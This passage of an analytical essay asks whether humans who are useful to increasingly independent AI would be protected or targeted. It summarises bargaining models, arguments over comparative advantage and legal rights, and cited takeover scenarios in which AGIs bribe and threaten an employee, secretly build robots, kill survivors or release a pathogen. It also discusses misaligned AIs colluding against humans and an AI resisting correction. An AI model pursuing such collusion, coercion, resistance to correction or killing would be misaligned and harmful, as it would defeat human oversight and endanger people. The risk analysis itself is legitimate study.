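In another of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of the population controls what the AI depends on, such as computing and its supply chain. Even if the AI does not care about people, this elite is better off than before AI until the AI's independence passes 0.92. The other 95 percent need the AI to be quite strongly aligned (α = 0.81) to be better off when its independence is only 0.5, because he assumes they have less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. If they matched the elite on both, they would need no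 alignment at that level of independence. Whether most people share in the elite's gains depends on how the elite treats them.

### Three arguments that people will be safe without alignment

*Legal rights.* As Mohseni recounts, the legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein argue that if AI systems could own property and make contracts, people and AIs would have reason to keep trading peacefully. Mohseni replies that an AI will respect this arrangement only while it gains more from further trade than from breaking the rules. Debtors in the Pale of Settlement probably turned on their lenders for a similar reason, when turmoil made years of future credit doubtful. An AI that expected robots to replace people within a few years would also have little future trade to lose. Salib and Goldstein do not extend their argument to the most capable AIs, which they write "may simply not need anything from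 humans."

An AI that no longer needed people might still obey a court that could take away its property. In the model, losing property is a harm that people can impose on the AI, so the court has to remain strong enough to impose it. If another AI enforces the law, people depend on whether that AI cares about them.

The economics writer Noah Smith argues from comparative advantage that people might still have well-paid jobs even if AI did everything better. Suppose an hour of computing can produce either research worth 100 or ten invoices, and a person can produce one invoice an hour. Each invoice the AI produces takes computing time that could have produced research worth 10, so the AI would gain by paying a person less than 10 for each one.

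Smith's argument depends on computing being scarce. If anyone could use energy worth 2 to make another hour of computing, enough to write ten invoices, nobody would pay a person more than 0.2 to write one. Smith himself notes that if energy can be turned into computing, it could be profitable to starve people to make more AI.

Mohseni accepts that comparative advantage gives people something to offer, but doubts that it will be enough. If their work raises the AI's output from 95 to 100, the AI will give up at most 5 percent of the resources for it. People would then be better off than before AI only if AI had made them more than 20 times as productive, so that they could live as well as before on less than 5 percent of the resources. Competition between workers could also push their pay below the value they add. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once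 tractors and motor vehicles could do their work, even though horses could presumably still pull ploughs.

Barnett argues that an AI which no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. Patrons that wanted to be rid of their workers often had a motive besides no longer needing them, such as the hatred that destroyed the Łódź ghetto, and an AI might have no such motive. People who care only about what they consume would also take few resources to satisfy.

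Mohseni agrees that an AI could leave people alone if it could get everything it wanted without touching what they have. But an AI with insatiable goals would want land, energy and materials, and it could harm people without attacking them by outbidding them for these resources. He also points out that people may value being able to correct an AI, as well as what they consume. An AI with limited goals might feed everyone and still resist correction, because correction could stop it from reaching those goals. In his model, the better correction works, the more the AI must care about people to accept it.

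Barnett's argument seems strongest for an AI with modest goals and plenty of resources. But if the AI's goals or circumstances changed, people would have no way to make it stay indifferent. Mohseni recommends making binding arrangements while AI still needs people, because later promises have the same commitment problem as those made to the harkis.

### Whether dependence makes AI kinder

Mohseni assumes that the AI cares about people and asks what follows. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask whether dependence on people could make helpful AI more common. In their model, AIs in the same family share software and infrastructure, so a single fault can bring them all down. People then help to restore them. If people favour the systems that have been useful to them, helping people works like insurance against such faults.

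In a simplified example of this idea, one family of AIs helps people and grows by half in a normal year, while a selfish family doubles. Every fifth year a fault strikes both, and people restore the helpful family to 80 percent of its size but let the selfish one shrink to 10 percent.

| After a fault | Growth of the helpful family over five years | Growth of the selfish family over five years |
|---|---|---|
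| People restore mainly the helpful family | 4 times | 1.6 times |
| People restore both families equally | 4 times | 13 times |
| The selfish family restores itself to half its size | 4 times | 8 times |

The helpful family of AIs wins only if people can tell which AIs have helped them and the selfish family cannot recover without people. Lo and Zhao expect both conditions to weaken. People have less reason to judge AIs when those who do not judge them share the benefits, and AI systems can invest in repairing themselves.

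They also find that dependence can protect people even when it does not make AI helpful enough for them to thrive. If AI cannot restore itself and the human population shrinks, fewer people are left to repair the AI, so faults reduce its numbers and it does less harm. Under their assumptions, such an AI cannot drive humanity to extinction, though a great many people could still die. This protection disappears when AI can grow without human help.

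### What competition between AIs changes

Mohseni also considers several AIs competing to work with the same people. Suppose two AIs, each with κ = 100 and θ = 0.2, bid for a population that can work with only one of them. Each would produce 20 alone and 100 with people's help, so they bid until the winner gives people 80 percent of the output and keeps 20 percent. Competition gives people the full value their work adds, but that value still falls to zero as the AIs become independent of them.

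In Mohseni's model, the AI that loses the bidding goes back to producing 20 alone. The model includes no way for it to attack the people its competitor has won, even though killing them would cut the competitor's output from 100 to 20.

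## Whether a war between AI factions would make useful people targets

An AI faction that lost the bidding for a group of workers might kill them to keep a rival from using them. No war between AI factions has happened, so all writing about one is argument or invented scenario. Human wars provide evidence about only a few of the steps in this reasoning.

### Who would fight on which side

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects that no single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. Barnett expects AIs with their own goals to instead seek legal rights, get jobs and trade their labour for property, and thinks people might well gain from this. If there were wars, Barnett would expect AIs to fight other AIs, with people divided among the sides, and would blame the wars on a breakdown of the institutions that keep the peace.

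Some critics agree that both sides would include humans and AIs, because an AI that escaped its developers would look for human allies and its opponents would have AI systems too. They add that the AIs on the developers' side might also be misaligned and care little who won. People on that side would then depend on a patron that could change sides. Others expect rival AIs to settle with each other and exclude people from the agreement, as European empires often did with their local allies.

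If people withheld their labour from every AI together instead of dividing among the factions, no faction would have human workers for a rival to attack. People would also keep the leverage that competing workers lose in Mohseni's model. But states that already distrust one another would find this very hard to arrange.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes several ways in which AI could lead to omnicide, the killing of all or almost all people. In one of them, a social media AI bribes and frightens an employee of an AI company into handing over an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system better than people at all essential economic work. The two AIs then announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. More than a few percent but less than half of humanity, including the staff of the company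 that made the robots, accepts them as the new government. A world war breaks out between people who accept AGI rule and people who reject it. Much of humanity dies, and the side that accepts AGI rule wins with the AGIs' help.

The AGIs keep the survivors entertained to avoid further conflict, and secretly build enough robots to run the economy without them. Then they harvest the survivors, along with the rest of the living world, for fuel and building materials. Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility that people can still prevent, and they do not estimate how likely it is. The two AGIs rule together, so this is not quite a war between AI factions. People who side with the AGIs are better off during the war but are not spared afterwards, and unlike the harkis, they have no other country to flee to.

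### What the case for exposure assumes

The argument that an AI faction would attack its rival's human workers has five premises:

1. The factions fight openly.
2. Each depends on people whom the other can identify.
3. Losing those people hurts a faction more than losing chips, power or networks.
4. The attacker gains more by killing them than by hiring or seizing them.
5. Their patron cannot guard them well enough to make attacks pointless.

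### Would AI factions fight each other?

Rival AIs might prefer to unite against people. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* compares rival AIs and people to two acquaintances and a stranger who are interrogated separately. The acquaintances can guess each other's alibi, so their accounts match and the stranger's looks like a lie, although neither meant the stranger any harm. AIs that understand one another better than they understand people might likewise cooperate at people's expense. The post also suggests that a superintelligent AI could write down its values formally. Two AIs that could check each other's values would find it easier to trust a deal.

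Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that a balance of power among AIs controlled by many different parties does not protect people if the AIs' goals differ from people's and the AIs are willing to coordinate.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that AIs able to solve human cooperation problems may create more complex ones of their own, just as adults can stop children fighting and still fight each other. AI could help settle disputes by finding compromises, monitoring agreements or mediating. But people also adopt AI to get ahead of their competitors, and handing decisions to it could make conflicts start faster and grow larger.

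This premise seems the most doubtful of the five. Even if AIs did fight, they might do it by hacking, and the weaker side might give in before anyone was hurt. But if the AIs united against humanity instead, the workers might still be attacked by other people, who might see anyone keeping the machines running as a collaborator.

### Could a rival identify the workers?

Many of the people who keep AI running do work that several AI companies depend on. A grid engineer helps supply power to every data centre in the region, and one chip plant may supply several competitors. Killing such people would not hurt any one faction in particular.

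In a war, each AI faction would probably want suppliers that its rival could not use. Some workers already serve only one company, such as the technicians who replace failed parts in its buildings. AI systems could also identify a rival's workers by searching payrolls, photographs and phone records, far faster than Baghdad's militias could by studying faces at the gates of the Green Zone. It therefore seems plausible that people who work inside a faction's own facilities would become targets, and much less plausible that people who supply everyone would.

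### Machines or people?

A rival that can make only a few attacks will choose the targets whose loss does the most damage. Suppose a data centre produces 10 units of value a month for its faction. If a strike destroys the building and a new one takes 18 months, the faction loses 180 units. If the strike kills the technicians and replacements arrive in two months, the faction loses at most 20. Data centres are also large, fixed and easy to find.

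Chip making could be different. A post by AI Impacts, a research group, describes a supply chain in which each step has only a few key players and much of the knowledge exists only in people's heads. If rebuilding that knowledge took longer than rebuilding a factory, killing the engineers would do more lasting damage than bombing the factory.

Iran hit data centres in the recent war in the Gulf. It began its strikes in early March 2026, in retaliation for an American and Israeli military campaign, and its targets included Gulf states that host American bases. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, quotes Amazon's statement that the strikes hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates directly and that a drone landed close to another in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and water used to fight the fires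 did further damage. A second group of data centres in Bahrain failed in April, which took Amazon's whole Bahrain region offline.

In September Amazon said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reports that the affected sites were still offline. Markovic mentions no staff casualties, though this does not prove there were none.

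About a month after the strikes began, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened 18 companies that they accused of links to American espionage, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IRGC Threatens 18 US Firms as Middle East Conflict Deepens* quotes the Guards as promising the "destruction of their relevant units" for every further assassination in Iran, starting on the evening of 1 April. The Guards told employees to leave their workplaces at once to save their lives. According to Semafor's *Jittery tech firms boost security on Iran threats* (2026), they also told residents within a kilometre to leave, and technology companies tightened security as far away as the United States.

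The warning suggests that the Guards were aiming at the companies' facilities and did not need to kill the staff. But an attacker can also use a warning to disrupt an office or plant by keeping its staff away. The threat was also a response to killings of prominent Iranians, so the attacks in this war were not limited to machines. One campaign against data centres cannot show whether attackers in general would spare the engineers.

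This premise also matters less if attacks are cheap. A faction with thousands of drones could hit the chips and the people.

### Killing, hiring or seizing

People with rare knowledge are worth recruiting. In the earlier example, the interpreter's work was worth 10 to the patron and 6 to the rival, so killing the interpreter gained the rival 10 and recruiting the interpreter gained it 16 minus pay. AI would make recruiting easier, because a faction could send a personal offer to every engineer on the other side at once. Cold Takes describes a scenario in which AIs win human allies by telling them that AI will probably end up in charge and will then treat its friends better.

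Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests another reason for restraint. An AI trying to take over might kill fewer people to keep human allies for a transitional period. A faction known for killing its enemy's workers would find it harder to persuade the rest to change sides.

However, recruiting works only if the recruits can bring their usefulness with them. A grid operator who changes sides cannot take the grid along, so the rival gains 10 minus pay. It gains more by killing the operator if the attack costs less than the pay. The recruits also need somewhere to go. A faction that fights with drones and software may be unable to hold prisoners or shelter defectors, like insurgents who can enter a village at night but cannot stay. Its promises of good treatment would also have a commitment problem, as France's did.

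Threats might replace most of the killing. The insurgents in Basra had to push letters under people's doors, but an AI could write to every technician in a country and mention each one's address and children. The factions would most likely send offers and threats to many workers and kill enough people to make the threats believable, mostly those who could not usefully change sides.

### Could the patron guard them?

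An AI patron could watch every road to a worker's home without getting tired, and might guard people better than any army has. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, staff at robotics companies become more loyal to their employers than to their countries, partly because the companies can protect them. When governments attack the companies, one company releases a lethal pathogen. Because its employees are useful, they get a vaccine that nobody else has, which the company also hopes to use as a bargaining chip. The bargaining fails and most of humanity dies.

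But AI would help attackers too, and the worked model in the fourth section implies that cheaper attacks would matter more than cheaper guards. If a unit of guarding costs p and an attack costs c, the patron deters attacks on groups worth up to

4c²/p

With c at 2 and p at 1, the limit is 16. If AI halves both costs, the limit falls to 8. A group worth 9, which was safe before, now faces an attack with a 24 percent chance of success. To keep the limit at 16 when the cost of attacking halves, the cost of guarding would have to fall to a quarter of its original level.

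Some workers would also be much easier to guard than others. A faction could house a data centre's technicians on site, but the people who maintain a power grid have to travel along it.

### When both factions need the same workers

The Americans' enemies in Iraq had little need for the Americans' interpreters, but rival AI factions might all need the same chip engineers. Attacking the engineers would then also hurt the attacker, an effect the worked model left out.

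Suppose that killing a group of workers costs the attacking faction a in lost services, costs its enemy b, and takes an attack costing c. If the attacker counts its enemy's loss as its own gain, it attacks only if

b − a > c

| Who needs the workers | Attacker's own loss, a | Enemy's loss, b | Gain before the cost of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the enemy | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Both factions equally | 30 | 30 | 0 |
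| Both, but the attacker has a stockpile | 10 | 30 | 20 |

With c at 2, the attacker would leave the workers alone only in the second row, where they are just as useful to the enemy as in the first row but are safe without guards. Lenders in plague-stricken towns had some of this protection, because the neighbours who could have attacked them would soon need to borrow.

Shared dependence is fragile, however, partly because factions can stockpile chips. AI Impacts estimates that an AI chip lasts about five to seven years. If a faction's chips are evenly spread in age and last six years, it would lose only a sixth of them in the first year after the last chip plant closed. A faction that expected to win within months might therefore destroy a plant that it would need later. Power is harder to store, so losing the engineers who run a shared grid would harm both factions almost at once. Those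 engineers should be safer than the chip makers, but only if the factions do share the grid.

Equal dependence may not be enough either. Suppose faction A has 100 chips and faction B has 50, and each faction's chance of winning equals its share of all chips. A plant will make 60 more this year and sell half to each.

| | A's chips | B's chips | A's chance of winning | Chips the winner controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
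| The plant keeps working | 130 | 80 | 62% | 210 |
| A destroys the plant | 100 | 50 | 67% | 150 |

If A destroys the plant, each faction loses 30 chips. That is a larger share of B's chips than of A's, so A's chance of winning rises from 62 to 67 percent, but the winner ends up with 150 chips instead of 210. A should leave the plant alone if it wants to maximize its expected number of chips, and destroy it if it cares only about winning. Shared workers are therefore in more danger when a faction believes that losing the war means its own destruction.

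Factions may also stop needing people at different times. Critch and Tsimerman describe a war between states in which robots make each country less dependent on trade, so that each comes to see its relations with the others as expendable. Similarly, the first faction to build chips without people could kill the engineers its rivals still needed. In the first table's terms, a might fall from 30 to 5 while b stayed at 30. An attack would then gain 25, before subtracting the resources it used, and the engineers would go from completely safe to a prime target. In the worked model, the faction that still needed them could not guard them heavily enough to deter the attack, which would have an 18 percent chance of success.

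People who serve only one faction, including its informants, fighters and technicians, have no such protection at any stage.

### How AI patrons might differ from human ones

Human patrons sometimes protect people who are no longer useful to them, because someone on the patron's side feels an obligation, as some French officers did toward the harkis. An AI faction has no relatives among its workers, and no one on its side may feel such an obligation unless its developers succeeded in making it care about people or its human allies insist on protecting them. But much of the killing in Algeria came from hatred and a desire for revenge, and a victorious AI might feel neither. Redwood Research considers it possible but unlikely that AIs would actively want to kill people. An AI might still punish its enemy's former workers to deter others, and the people on its side could hold grudges.

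An AI faction may also stop needing its workers much more suddenly than an army would. An army needs years to train a new interpreter or engineer, but once one robot can do a job, a faction can copy its software to every other robot. Some jobs could disappear even faster. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of AGI rule, companies run by AGIs employ people only because society does not allow AGIs to act freely in public, and many employees realise that robots could do their work. These employees are useful only while that restriction lasts. A faction that expects to replace its workers soon has little reason to build shelters for them.

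AI systems could also be much better at identifying who worked for whom. An AI with access to bank payments, messages and location records might identify nearly everyone who had worked for its rival, including people who had stopped long ago. Kalyvas argues that armed groups kill indiscriminately partly because they lack information. If he is right, better information should make the workers' neighbours and relatives safer but the workers less safe. The patron's own records would carry the same risk as the list that Britain leaked.

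### Specialists, replaceable workers and people nobody needs

The balance between protection and exposure would differ between groups and shift as factions came to need people less. The table shows which effect is more likely to dominate if the factions fight.

| | All factions need people | One faction no longer does | No faction does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indispensable specialists | Protection if factions share them, exposure if only one uses them | Exposure | Neither |
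| Replaceable workers | Exposure, but weak | Exposure, but weak | Neither |
| People no faction needs | Neither | Neither | Neither |

*Indispensable specialists*, such as the few engineers who understand one step of chip making, have the most to gain and lose from being useful. Their patron will spend heavily on guards, and while every faction relies on them, they may be among the safest people in the war. Once one faction can do without them, it has a strong reason to kill them, and their patron can't fully protect them. The danger is also more likely to outweigh the protection for specialists who serve only one faction, unless the rival can recruit them. They might be safer if they could credibly offer to work for both sides.

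*Replaceable workers*, such as most builders and maintenance staff, matter little individually. Their patron has no reason to guard them heavily, and a rival gains little by killing them one at a time. But they work in places that rivals want to destroy, and killing a few may frighten away the rest. Iraqi interpreters were replaceable, and militias still killed many of them. Here too, usefulness probably exposes people more than it protects them, although the extra risk to each person should be smaller than for an exclusive specialist. As a group they could be as necessary as Sparta's helots, which would give a patron good reason not to kill them all.

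*People no faction needs* might be safer early in a war, when factions are attacking each other's workers, than anyone who has taken a side, provided they live far from the targets. Their danger comes from being in the way of an AI's industrial expansion. Redwood Research estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay that expansion by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. An AI that cared about people even slightly might therefore keep them alive.

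The same delay matters much more in a war. An AI with no competitors can lose a month without much harm, but a faction racing an equal might lose everything by it. Redwood Research lists such a race as one of the cases in which a slight concern for people would not be enough. It also warns that having many rogue AIs makes it more likely that one would benefit from killing people on a huge scale, for example with a pandemic. Its overall guess is that about half of all people would die if misaligned AIs took over, though it describes the notes behind this figure as low-effort and very speculative.

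Specialists and replaceable workers would join this last group when the dependence period ended. The people they had worked against might hold that work against them, even if their new rulers did not.
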